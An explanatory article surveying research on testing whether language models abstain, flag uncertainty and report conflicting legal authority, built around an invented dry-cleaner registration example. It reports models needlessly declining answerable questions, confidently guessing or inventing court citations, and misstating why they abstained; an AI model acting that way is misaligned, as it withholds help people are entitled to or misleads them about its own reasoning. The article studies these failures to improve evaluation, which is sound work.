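# Testing whether language models decline to answer, signal uncertainty and report disagreement

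## Three behaviours and the situations that call for them

People now routinely put legal questions to language models, and most tests of the replies check only whether they match the correct answer. Researchers have begun to test separately for three other useful behaviours. The first is abstention, where the model declines to give a definite answer, for instance by pointing out that the information is insufficient. The second is an uncertainty flag, which is words or a number indicating how likely the answer is to be wrong. The third is a disagreement report, where the model states that courts, agencies or other sources conflict and describes each position.

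Whether any of these makes for a good reply depends on the information the model had. In an invented example, the owner of a dry-cleaning shop asks whether she must register with the environmental agency. Her cleaning machine has a tank that holds 300 litres of solvent. Three sections of the (fictitious) solvent regulations are relevant to her question. Section 2 defines "storing" solvent to include keeping it in a machine's tank. Section 4 requires anyone who stores more than 200 litres to register within 30 days, "subject to section 9". Section 9 exempts hospital laundries.

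| What the model has | Reply that fits | Reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| All three sections and all the facts | Yes, register within 30 days | "Consult a lawyer" |
| Everything except section 9 | Abstention, naming the missing section | A flat "yes" |
| All three sections, but not the size of the tank | The rule in conditional form, and a question about the tank | A "yes" or "no" that assumes a size |
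| All the facts, but regulations with no definition of "storing" and two appeal courts that read the word differently | Disagreement report | "I don't know", or one court's view alone |

When the model has the full text and facts, the answer is yes. A reply that only sends the owner to a lawyer is then a false abstention, because the model could have answered correctly from what it had.

If section 9 is removed, a flat "yes" is no longer safe, because section 4 mentions an exception whose content the model cannot see. "Yes" would still be true of the complete regulations, but only by luck, since a model that ignores the gap would presumably give the same answer if section 9 exempted dry cleaners. The model would do better to name the missing section and ask for it. It could add that section 4 alone points towards registration, as long as it warns that section 9 could reverse this. The warning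 is an uncertainty flag, and it works well alongside the abstention.

When the owner forgets to mention the size of her tank, the missing information is about her case rather than the law. The model can state the whole rule (she must register only if the tank holds more than 200 litres) and ask her how much it holds. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, that abstaining should lead to a question or a further search rather than just end the conversation.

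The conflict between courts calls for a disagreement report. Suppose one appeal court has held that solvent in a machine's tank is "stored", and another of the same rank has held that it is "in use" and does not count. No higher court has taken up the point, and neither ruling binds the courts where the shop stands. A model that has both rulings in front of it and replies "I don't know" withholds what the owner needs. She is also likely to think that a document is missing, as when the model lacks section 9. Finding section 9 would solve her problem in that case, but no document would settle this one. She may search in vain or, worse, find one of the two rulings and stop there. A disagreement report gives her both rulings and their standing, from which she can work out that registering is the cautious course and that she would have an argument if the agency ever fined her for not doing so.

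Real courts disagree over words as plain as "storing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* gives the example of *Garner v Burr*, an English case reported in 1951. A man fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and towed it down the road behind a tractor. A statute made it an offence to use a "vehicle" on a road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle. The appeal court overturned the acquittal because the Lord Chief Justice thought the Act "clearly aimed at anything which will run on wheels" behind a tractor. The principle that courts should read criminal statutes narrowly conflicted with the principle that they should pursue Parliament's purpose, which here was to protect road surfaces. After the appeal, a reply that presented the two courts' views as an unresolved disagreement would mislead,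 because the appeal court outranks the magistrates. A good report of disagreement gives each authority's rank as well as its position.

### Missing knowledge and unsettled law

A model's hesitant reply can come from a gap in what it knows or from a gap in the law, and the wording may be identical. *The Order of Physical Law* (2025) calls indeterminacy "purely epistemological", meaning a matter of knowledge only, if the law produces a definite result once someone applies it fully to a complete set of facts. The missing section 9 and the missing tank size are gaps of this kind, because supplying them would remove the uncertainty. The split between the appeal courts is a case of legal indeterminacy, in which the law itself fails to settle a question. No amount of further reading would resolve it, and the question would stay open until a court or legislature closed it.

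A legal question can be open even when the law rules out some answers. Lawrence Solum, a legal scholar, drew the relevant distinction in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (1987), and the Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004) explains it by comparing two sets. One contains every result imaginable in a case, and the other contains only the results that a court could square with the law. If the second set has exactly one member, the law is determinate for that case. If the two sets are identical, so that any result would be legally acceptable, the law is indeterminate. The law is underdeterminate if it rules some results out but still leaves more than one. The dry cleaner's case is underdeterminate. She may or may not have to register, but no reading of the regulations classifies her shop as a hospital laundry or lets the agency seize it.

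Leiter (1995), in *Legal Indeterminacy*, thinks Solum makes too much of this. Leiter argues that for someone worried about whether judges' decisions are legitimate, it matters only that the law fails to justify a single outcome, not how many outcomes remain. That may be right about judges, but the number matters a great deal to someone asking for advice, because a reply that reduces an even split between two readings to "the law is unclear" leaves out most of what the law does establish.

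The missing tank size is a gap in the facts, but it can also be mistaken for legal indeterminacy because the answer depends on it. The Lexicon illustrates the difference with a man called Ben, who spends an afternoon on a California beach, reading and talking politics with friends. Nothing he did there amounts to monopolising trade under the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, however many questions a prosecutor asks. Adding a conspiratorial conversation about business would change the legal result, but it would also change the facts, and on the original facts the legal result was already clear. The rule in the dry cleaner's case is likewise clear whether the tank holds 150 litres or 300.

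Leiter fairly objects that writers pick examples of this sort because nobody would litigate them, so they reveal little about how settled antitrust law is where people do fight over it. Court records have the opposite bias. As the Lexicon notes, parties usually settle when the law plainly favours one side, so the disputes that reach trial or appeal will often be ones the law leaves open. A test drawn from reported decisions will therefore probably contain more unsettled questions than a lawyer meets in an ordinary week, and a test made of invented easy cases will contain fewer.

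Law can also be unsettled when no two authorities conflict. Careless driving may include driving on bald tyres, but if no rule fixes a minimum tread depth, some tyres are neither clearly bald nor clearly sound, and courts may never have ruled on them. A model should then reply that the standard leaves the case open and give any considerations a court would weigh. Inventing two opposing rulings to report would do harm. Philosophers of law dispute whether such cases have a right answer that nobody has yet established, but a tester mostly doesn't need to settle that, because what courts have said, and whether a higher court has since resolved the matter, is on public record.

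### Refusing because a request is harmful

Suppose the dry cleaner instead asks how to falsify her solvent log so that an inspector sees 190 litres. A model may well decline, but its refusal isn't evidence of whether it knows the solvent regulations. Wen and colleagues distinguish three grounds, any of which should lead a system to abstain: the question (it is ambiguous, the context is insufficient, or the available knowledge conflicts), the model's knowledge (it is too likely to be wrong), and human values (the request or the reply could compromise safety, privacy or fairness). A test of legal judgment concerns only the first two. If it also counts refusals on the third, a model that readily refuses risky requests will appear careful about legal questions.

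The confusion arises in practice. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested a group of models on 5,314 questions built from American court opinions. The content filter of one model's provider blocked a passage from a criminal case, so Demir reported that model's results on the remaining 5,313 questions. One missing question hardly matters in a test of that size, but the blocked share could be much larger in a test made up entirely of criminal cases.

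Wen and colleagues define abstention as the refusal to answer a query and treat it as a matter of degree. Their refusal score r runs from 0, where the system answers, to 1, where it abstains fully. It depends on three other scores, each also between 0 and 1: how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its reply, and how well the question and reply accord with human values. The system abstains fully if any of the three is 0 and answers if all three are 1. For other combinations, the designer has to choose a rule, such as a weighted average or a threshold. "I don't know" is full abstention. Their example of partial abstention is "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...".

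This definition is wide enough to include expressions of uncertainty and replies that offer conflicting conclusions, so uncertainty flags and disagreement reports both count as abstention. The survey's list of abstaining phrases is just as broad. It covers replies in which the model says it cannot assist, rejects the question, gives several perspectives without preferring one, answers cautiously with a disclaimer, or declines for lack of knowledge. That breadth suits a survey of a scattered literature, but for legal questions it hides the difference between the missing section and the divided courts. Wen and colleagues list conflicting knowledge among the situations in which a system should abstain. A tester who takes this to mean full abstention would give credit for "I don't know" in the case where that answer helps the dry cleaner least. Abstention therefore has a narrower meaning here,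 which is declining to give a definite answer, and a reply that sets out each side's position counts as a disagreement report.

### What accuracy records

Most published results for language models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that testers give to many models to compare them. For each question, the benchmark's makers record a reference answer, the one they count as correct. Accuracy is the share of all questions for which the model's response matches the reference answer.

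Accuracy counts "I can't tell" the same as a wrong answer. Suppose two models are each given the same 100 answerable questions. One answers every question and gets 72 right and 28 wrong. The other answers 80, gets 70 right and 10 wrong, and declines the rest. The first model scores higher, 72% to 70%, despite giving nearly three times as many wrong answers. Demir, drawing on earlier work by Kalai and colleagues, points out that under this kind of scoring a model that always guesses will beat one that admits it is unsure, and that models keep guessing when training rewards it.

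Benchmark makers can reduce this problem by writing questions whose reference answer is "cannot be determined", but they then have to decide when that answer is correct. If they keep "yes" as the reference answer in the dry cleaner's case without section 9, because the complete regulations say so, they will score a lucky guess as correct and a careful reply as wrong.

The scoring problem arises from a gap between the information a model has and the answers it gives. A model may decline a question it could answer correctly, or answer in a confident tone without a good basis. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that models tended not to express uncertainty even when their answers were wrong, and they warn that abstention is highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Changing the instruction from "answer yes or no" to "answer only if the text settles the matter" may shift the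 share of abstentions considerably, although the model itself hasn't changed. The gap matters most when the dry cleaner supplies no text. The model then relies on what it retained from training, and unless it flags uncertainty, she can't tell a solid recollection from a guess.

### Why law is a demanding setting

In legal work, a wrong answer is worse than an unnecessary abstention. As Demir puts it, a wrong answer can reach a court filing, while an unnecessary abstention means an extra lookup for a lawyer. The best-known example of a wrong answer reaching a filing is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and submitted at least six judicial decisions that did not exist. When the court asked about them, the lawyers produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined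 them $5,000.

Many more have followed. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material that an AI system made up, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Demir found 2,203 matters there on 19 October 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported that the count had reached 2,334 by 23 November. The database covers only cases that a court noticed and wrote about, so the true number is higher by an unknown amount. Without a figure for how many filings involved AI, the count is little help in estimating how often the tools go wrong.

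Demir also notes that in 933 of the 2,203 matters, a party cited a real authority for a point it does not support. Checking that the authority exists will not catch this error. A model would have prevented it by answering, "None of these decisions supports your point."

The trend is in dispute. Robert gives quarterly figures for 2026 that fall from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 just over halfway through the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits the fall to better models and tools, and does not think the total is very large overall. Demir doubts that newer models are fixing the problem and cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently decline. The latest model Demir mentions from that test is GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, so the two views may describe different periods. Lawyers who have read about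 the sanctions may also be checking more carefully.

When a model abstains, a lawyer with a research subscription and an hour to spare loses only the time it takes to look up the answer. But most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, and they often turn to these tools because they cannot get a lawyer. For them, an unnecessary "I can't say" may end the search. The dry cleaner, with 30 days to register and nobody else to ask, could miss her deadline because of it.

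## Writing the questions and the instructions

To test whether a model declines when it should, testers need questions for which declining is the right reply. They mostly make these by altering ordinary questions, because ready-made ones are scarce.

### Five ways to break a question

With a multiple-choice question, the tester can remove the correct option and see whether the model picks from what remains. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a test of eight recent models on Arctic science, replaces the correct option with another wrong one, and a legal test described later does much the same with the holdings of court decisions. The method takes little work, and the tester knows exactly what changed, but every remaining option must be plainly wrong. If the dry cleaner could choose between "within 30 days", "within 60 days" and "without undue delay", removing "within 30 days" would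 still leave a reasonable argument for "without undue delay".

A model may also assume, like a candidate in an exam, that it has to pick the least bad option. Some testers therefore add "I don't know" to the list. In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026) instead deleted that option from an existing benchmark, reasoning that an item which offers it always has a correct choice and so counts as answerable. A model given the option only has to recognise that none of the others is right, whereas a model without it has to depart from the format of the question. The second test is closer to what the dry cleaner needs, since she won't list "I can't tell" among her choices.

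Withholding a document resembles legal work more closely. The tester removes section 9 and asks the same question, as one later test does with provisions of fire-safety law. However, the model may not need the document to answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) considered using a set of web search queries whose accompanying passages lacked the answer, but dropped it because many of the queries could be understood and answered without a passage. Similarly, a model may remember the section removed from a well-known statute, a risk the tester can avoid by using an invented regulation.

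A question can also leave out a fact needed to answer it. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, use a problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call that gives the price per minute after the sixteenth minute but not before it. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, had a language model find and delete the details needed to answer medical exam questions. It matters how easy the gap is to notice. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of their items with a program that deleted everything before the question itself, which produced obviously incomplete items such as "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?" The dry cleaner's question doesn't look incomplete without the size of her tank, so a model could catch every obvious gap and still overlook that one.

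The tester can also build a mistake into the question. Asked when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, a small model called OLMo 7B replied that he began it in 1938. A legal version might be "How long does the exemption for dry cleaners in section 9 last?", where section 9 contains no such exemption. The right reply corrects the mistake. "Declining" here therefore means declining to answer the question as put, and a bare "I don't know" would be a poor response.

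Lastly, the tester can ask questions that nobody can answer yet, such as which country will host the Olympics in 2050. Every such question needs a date, because an answer may become available later. The Olympic committee will eventually choose a host, and a legal question that divides the appeal courts may be settled within months.

### Why each question needs an answerable twin

A model that declined everything would get full marks on these questions. To detect such a model, the tester needs to write an answerable version of each question and check that the model answers it correctly.

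*LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests how models answer from retrieved documents, shows why a test of abstention also needs answerable questions. Claude Sonnet 4 abstained correctly on every task in which the documents contradicted each other, while many other models relied on one source. But it also declined 25.9% of the questions it could have answered from the documents, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5. A tester who used only the contradictory items would have missed these unnecessary refusals and judged the model ideal.

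In the Arctic science test, ChatGPT Astra declined about 74% of the questions when the correct option was missing, but it also declined 63.0% of them when the correct option was there. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, declined none of the questions with the answer present. Across the eight models, removing the answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Without paired questions, the test would have measured little besides each model's general readiness to decline. Some of that readiness may be appropriate, since a model that doesn't know much about the Arctic is right to admit it. Paired questions are easier to interpret when the text supplies everything the answer requires, as the full solvent regulations do.

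A twin should differ from its partner as little as possible. Li and Gu wrote one for the payphone problem by restoring its one missing sentence. They then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the broken version alone, towards the replies it gives when told it may abstain. Its score on 744 other questions, some solvable and some not, rose from 66.9% to 86.6%. After the same training on the twin, the model scored 66.1%. Since the two problems share their subject, numbers and nearly all their wording, the missing sentence is the only plausible cause of the difference.

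If nobody can answer a question, the tester can't make it answerable by restoring a missing sentence. The closest match is a similar question with a known answer, and the two will match only loosely. A closer match is possible in law, because the tester can ask about the same point in a jurisdiction where the highest court has already ruled on it.

Mixing answerable and unanswerable questions has a history in reading comprehension tests, where a system answers questions about a paragraph. The original SQuAD, a large test of this type, contained only questions that the paragraph answered. SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang published in 2018, added questions that the paragraph didn't answer. In one item, the paragraph describes yearly events at the University of Chicago, including a scavenger hunt in May and a winter festival in January, and the question is what the university holds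 every February. A system that looks for the closest match will answer with the festival. Much of the later work on abstention follows the same pattern, with a supplied text, a tempting wrong answer and a label for whether the text answers the question.

### AbstentionBench

By 2025 many such tests existed, each covering one kind of question and counting abstentions in its own way. Kirichenko and colleagues, a team at Meta, set out to run them together. They reviewed 82 candidate datasets, kept 17 and made three more by deleting the context from maths and science questions. The resulting benchmark has 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions, which fall into six kinds:

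- questions with no known answer, such as the host of the 2050 Olympics
- questions with a false premise
- questions about recent events, where what the model learned in training may be stale
- subjective questions, including moral dilemmas
- questions whose context lacks a necessary detail
- questions whose wording leaves the user's intention unclear, such as "when is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?", which doesn't name the team

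The dry cleaner's missing section and missing tank size both belong with the questions that lack a necessary detail. None of the datasets is about law.

Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. It was instructed to count a clear caveat, a corrected premise or a reply offering several perspectives as an abstention, so a good report of disagreement would also count as one. The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

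The team tested 20 models, most of them from 2024, and none did well on every set of questions. Qwen2.5 32B, an open model of moderate size, had the highest average recall at 71%, followed by GPT-4o at 69%. Scores were close to perfect on one set of questions about unknowable things and close to zero on medical questions stripped of all information about the patient. Model size made almost no difference to recall. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had recall of 66%, 64% and 68%, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose from 70% to 74%.

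The best-known finding concerns reasoning models, which have learned through further training to write out their reasoning at length before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of these models with the ordinary models they were built from.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall of abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built from it | 81% | 46% |
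| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, built from it | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training reportedly lowered abstention by 24% on average. This figure is the mean of drops of 20 and 28 percentage points. Relative to the models' starting levels, the average drop is about 35%.

The models' written reasoning suggests how this happens. In one item, the program had deleted the ladder's length from a question about how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall. The reasoning from s1.1 included several statements that no length was given, but the model tried different lengths, worked backwards from the four options and chose 6√2 metres per second. In general, the grading model found many more expressions of uncertainty when it was given the reasoning as well as the final answer. The models often gave an answer even when their reasoning mentioned the missing information. A larger reasoning budget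 raised s1.1's accuracy, but its abstention did not improve on some datasets and got worse on others.

However, two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule, and other results in the same study are much milder. Tülu 3 is a family of open models whose makers released a copy after each stage of training. The last stage, which rewards correct final answers in maths and similar tasks, lowered recall by two points in the 8-billion-parameter version and by one point in the 70-billion version. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, had 80% accuracy and 66% recall, level with the recall of the plain Llama 3.3. The set-up may also have exaggerated the fall. To get a final answer from s1.1, the team added the words "Final Answer:" after its working, which does little to prompt a model to decline.

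The emphasis on recall also deserves some caution. Kirichenko and colleagues justified it by reporting that models rarely declined answerable questions. In Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, a version of the benchmark in a public library of model tests, Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 65.7% on a subset of 2,104 questions, in line with the original. But only 54.2% of the model's abstentions were on questions that called for abstention. That percentage depends partly on how many answerable questions the subset contains, but the model may still have declined many of them, which recall doesn't measure.

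### Newer models

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) nearly repeated the earlier experiment in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 school maths problems from QuestBench, each with one quantity removed. They compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of six open models, and told the reasoning versions in advance that information might be missing. The reasoning versions again showed a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. They needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, but then continued reasoning.

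The same team gave 24 of the questions to people recruited online and analysed the replies of 83 of them. These people recognised unanswerable questions well above chance and more reliably than any of the reasoning models, and they took about as long on them as on answerable ones. The team also trained small reasoning models by rewarding them for stopping once they had established whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and their reasoning became 44% shorter.

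Li and Gu found a similar baseline in Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Without special instructions, both models solved roughly nine in ten of the answerable problems but abstained on fewer than half of the unanswerable ones.

All of these are fairly small open models. The Arctic science test includes much stronger ones, including two from OpenAI. When the answer was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol declined 0.2% of the questions and Astra declined 63.0% of the same questions. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2025 because the test is different. Still, such a large gap between two models from the same company suggests that the details of training now matter more than whether a model reasons at length.

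### Offering a way out

Wen and colleagues warned that abstention depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, which can matter more than the choice of model. Li and Gu added two sentences that told the model to answer if the given information allowed it and to abstain if not. Correct abstentions by Qwen3-4B rose from 47.0% to 74.8%, while false abstentions rose only from 0.0% to 0.6% and accuracy on the solvable problems barely changed. So a model that scores low without such instructions may still be able to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but answer both because it treats an answer as what the user wants.

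Giving models the option to decline can also make them less accurate. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 logic problems, each with enough premises to determine whether a conclusion was true or false. The revised text of the study covers DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. When the team added "Unknown" as a third choice, accuracy fell by 19.8 points and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. The rate ranged from 15.4% for Gemini on the easier set of problems to 69.4% for GPT-5.4-nano on the harder one.

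Changing the label of the extra answer choice from "Unknown" to "Cerulean" or "Triangular" produced nearly as many abstentions, and one model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When Ling and colleagues removed the extra choice and asked again, the models got about 66% of the problems they had abstained on right, compared with 50% for guessing. The team concludes that the models could answer but had indicated that they couldn't.

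That is probably true of only a minority of the problems. If a model can solve some of them and guesses on the rest with a 50% chance of being right, it reaches 66% by solving about 32% and guessing half of the other 68% correctly. So on roughly two thirds of the abandoned problems, "Unknown" may have been an honest description of the model's own state. But the models gave the wrong reason for abstaining. When asked, they said between 94.6% and 100% of the time that the problem was objectively unanswerable, when it wasn't. If a model made the same error with the dry cleaner and told her "the regulations don't say", she would go looking for a missing rule when the model had merely failed to work through the ones it had.

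The extra choice also prevented mistakes. In the published results, averaged over the three models and two sets of problems, about 79% of answers were right and 21% wrong without it. With it, about 59% were right, 6% were wrong, and the rest were "Unknown". Right answers fell by about 20 percentage points and wrong answers by about 15. This is a net loss if a wrong answer does no more harm than a right one does good, but a net gain if it does twice as much harm.

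Machcha and colleagues judged such options more favorably in a study of medical exam questions. They prepared each question in four versions: the original, the original with an option to abstain, one with crucial details deleted, and one with both changes. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses the model's probability for each option to build a shortlist meant to contain the correct one at least 90% of the time. A longer shortlist means the model is less certain. Adding the option to abstain generally made the shortlists longer and abstention more common. Deleting details had a much smaller effect by itself, and combining the two changes had the largest. GPT-4.1 was among the exceptions, as its uncertainty did not always rise. The team concluded that explicit options make abstention safer, while larger models and more elaborate prompts bring little improvement.

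The shortlists may have grown longer partly because the extra option gave the models one more candidate to include. Deleting details had a smaller effect, which is less reassuring than the headline result because it means the models responded more to being offered the extra option than to having a reason to choose it.

The medical and logic findings are compatible. An explicit option makes declining easier in both settings, and the mix of questions determines whether the result looks like a gain or a loss. Every problem in the main logic experiment had an answer, so every extra abstention was a mistake. Half of the medical versions lacked details that the answer depended on, and there an extra abstention is usually what a doctor would want. Ling and colleagues also gave the same models a separate set of problems that the premises left open, and the models chose "Unknown" far more often on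 these than on the solvable ones.

The type of question matters too. Both teams used MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" to 500 complete MedQA questions, their three models chose it between 0.6% and 2.5% of the time and lost at most 2.9 points of accuracy. The option was therefore nearly harmless in the setting where the medical study recommends it. But adding a way to abstain sometimes does little good. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues removed the correct answer from medical questions and added "I abstain", which they presented as a decision with consequences for safety. Models hardly ever chose it.

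It isn't clear why logic problems are so different. Giving them lettered options like those in MedQA changed little, so the layout is not the cause, but abstention rose with the number of steps in the proof. That should worry anyone writing legal questions. The dry cleaner's case looks more like the logic problems than like a medical exam, because the model has to work through a definition, a threshold and an exception before answering yes or no. A tester who adds "cannot tell" to such questions should run both twins with and without that option, in order to separate abstentions caused by the missing section from those caused by the option.

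### Stating a price for errors

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested whether models are more careful when told the penalty for a wrong answer. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, questions from three datasets: GSM8K (school maths), MedQA and GPQA (graduate science). Every prompt allowed the model to reply "I don't know". One condition mentioned no penalty. In the other four, they told the model to maximise its expected score. A correct answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, depending on the condition. Testing 11 models in five conditions on three datasets took 165 runs.

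If a wrong answer loses 100 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure (the section on scoring explains the formula). On MedQA no model declined a question in any condition, across about 70,000 replies, although between 6% and 36% of the answers were wrong. At the highest penalty, even a model that is wrong only 6% of the time would average about minus five points per question, whereas declining every question would score zero. Abstention was almost as rare in maths. In one case DeepSeek-V3 called a problem ambiguous, mentioned the five-point penalty, wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know" and then gave a wrong figure to the nearest cent.

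The exception was GPQA, where GPT-4o declined 4.91% of questions with no penalty and 20.76% with a 100-point penalty, and DeepSeek's ordinary chat model went from 1.56% to 10.94%. GPQA questions are much harder, which helps explain why the penalties had no clear effect on MedQA. A model that is highly confident in a wrong answer will give it whatever the penalty, so the experiment can't easily distinguish a model that ignores the penalty from one that takes it into account but is overconfident. The GPQA results suggest that some of the models do take penalties into account when their confidence is low.

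Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. Yet the two sentences Li and Gu used worked very well, possibly because their task was different. A model can find a missing premise by reading the text. The exam questions were complete, so any gap was in the model's own knowledge, where it is harder to see. If that explains the different results, an instruction to abstain will help the dry cleaner more when she pastes in the regulations without section 9 than when she asks without supplying any text. The studies also used different models, so this explanation is a conjecture.

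Training with penalties worked better than stating them. Mohamadi and colleagues used the same point system as the reward when training small models, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. On hard maths problems, a model trained with no penalty for errors answered 88.5% correctly and 11.4% wrongly. With a one-point penalty, correct answers fell slightly to 87.6% and wrong ones fell to 6.25%. A ten-point penalty reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model declined to answer more than a third of the problems.

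### Faulty reference labels

Careful questions and instructions achieve little if the reference answers are wrong. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public benchmarks in which a model applies written rules to a case. In one, the rule on a tax form is to enter zero if a subtraction gives zero or less. The program that produced the reference answers instead carried forward -$1,090, which gave a refund of $387 rather than the correct tax of $703. Restoring the zero changed 27 of 300 reference answers. In another benchmark, the scoring code deleted decimal points, turning $259,487.13 into almost $26 million. Correcting this raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

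Some of these faults affect how abstention is scored. LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, includes questions about American tax law that give the model only selected passages of a statute, though the answers are based on the whole statute. In one question, the passages leave out the tax rates. A model gets no credit for asking for them, even though it would get credit for guessing or remembering the right result.

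The clearest fault was in PolicyGuardBench, where the model reads a policy and a summary of what a software agent did, then decides whether the agent broke the policy. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of records, 780 records in all, in which the model's input was identical within each group but the labels conflicted.

No model can reliably get every record right in a group with the same text but conflicting labels. Suppose the benchmark labels two of three records with the same text "violation" and the third "no violation". A model that always gives the same text the same answer will get either one or two right. A model that varies its answers at random might get all three right by luck, but it will average no more than two. In general, the expected number of errors in a group is at least the number of records with the less common label. The stricter of the benchmark's two test sets has 60 conflicting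 groups among its 11,545 records. The minimum across these groups is 61 errors, so the highest possible score for a consistent model is just below 99.5%.

Half a percentage point matters only when comparing models near the top. But the search could find only exact duplicates, so it would have missed a wrong label on any text that occurs once. The conflicts also don't prove that any particular label is wrong. Two agents may have done different things, one of them forbidden, and the summaries may have left out the difference. Each label would then be right for the full record, but the right reply to the summary would be that it doesn't give enough information, and the test doesn't permit that answer. ShARC, a benchmark in which the model may either answer a question about a rule or ask for more information, has two records with the same visible text. The reference answer is "No" for one and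 a request for clarification for the other, and only an annotation hidden from the model distinguishes them.

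## Classifying what the model did

In a multiple-choice test, the letter the model picks is already a label. When the model replies in prose, someone has to decide whether the reply is an answer, an abstention or a mixture of the two before a tester can count anything. In one study described below, changing how the same replies were classified moved the average abstention rate from 17% to almost 50%.

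### Keyword rules, human coders and model judges

The simplest method is to have a program search each reply for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" and mark every match as a refusal. It always gives the same reply the same label, but it makes obvious mistakes. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a reply to a medical question that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and then offers advice. A filter that looks for "sorry" counts this as a refusal.

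Replies that open with a protest and then give an answer cause a similar problem. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) first used a keyword method that marked many of these replies as refusals. The paper corrected this by searching for phrases such as "leaning towards yes" before searching for refusal phrases. These replies usually contain both kinds of phrase, so the label depends on which kind the program looks for first.

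Human coders can read the whole reply, and in law there may be no good substitute for them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested leading AI legal research tools. They refused to let such tools check themselves, because legal work depends so heavily on whether an authority supports a point. Their coders graded the responses by hand, which they describe as expensive and time-consuming.

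Many studies now use a model judge, a language model that reads each reply and labels it according to written instructions. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which reviews ways of detecting refusals, describes judges as more flexible than phrase lists and better at catching refusals that depend on context. When a judge disagrees with human coders, the humans' assumptions may be at fault, because what counts as a refusal is partly subjective.

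Testers can also combine methods. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a keyword filter labelled about 72% of replies as full refusals, and a language model sorted the rest into compliance, refusal and partial refusal. A partial refusal follows the instruction but adds a disclaimer or some element of refusal. Because the filter ran first, it would have counted a partial refusal as a full one if the reply contained any of the filter's listed phrases.

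### One hedged reply under five schemes

Suppose the dry cleaner's model isn't given section 9 and replies: "I can't confirm from these extracts whether section 9 exempts you. But section 4 requires anyone who stores more than 200 litres to register within 30 days. Your machine holds 300, so you probably have to register."

Three recent studies have explicit rules for a reply like this. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that answer questions from Korean policy reports. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) used questions about a video game. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) used questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. The table applies their rules, and those of two studies already mentioned, to the reply.

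| Study | Rule that applies | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Khoeurn and colleagues | Contains "cannot be confirmed" and has fewer than 400 characters | Clean refusal |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | A clear caveat counts as abstaining | Abstention |
| *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias* | Follows the instruction but adds a disclaimer | Partial refusal |
| Thakur and colleagues | Says that information is missing, then answers anyway | Attempted answer |
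| Franzone and colleagues | Gives a legal conclusion, with or without caveats | Attempted |

Khoeurn and colleagues define a "clean refusal" as a reply in which the model declines to answer without supplying a substitute, and a "hedge" as one in which it admits a gap and carries on. By these definitions, the dry cleaner's reply is a hedge. But their program uses length to tell the two apart, so it mislabels a short hedge containing the refusal phrase as a clean refusal.

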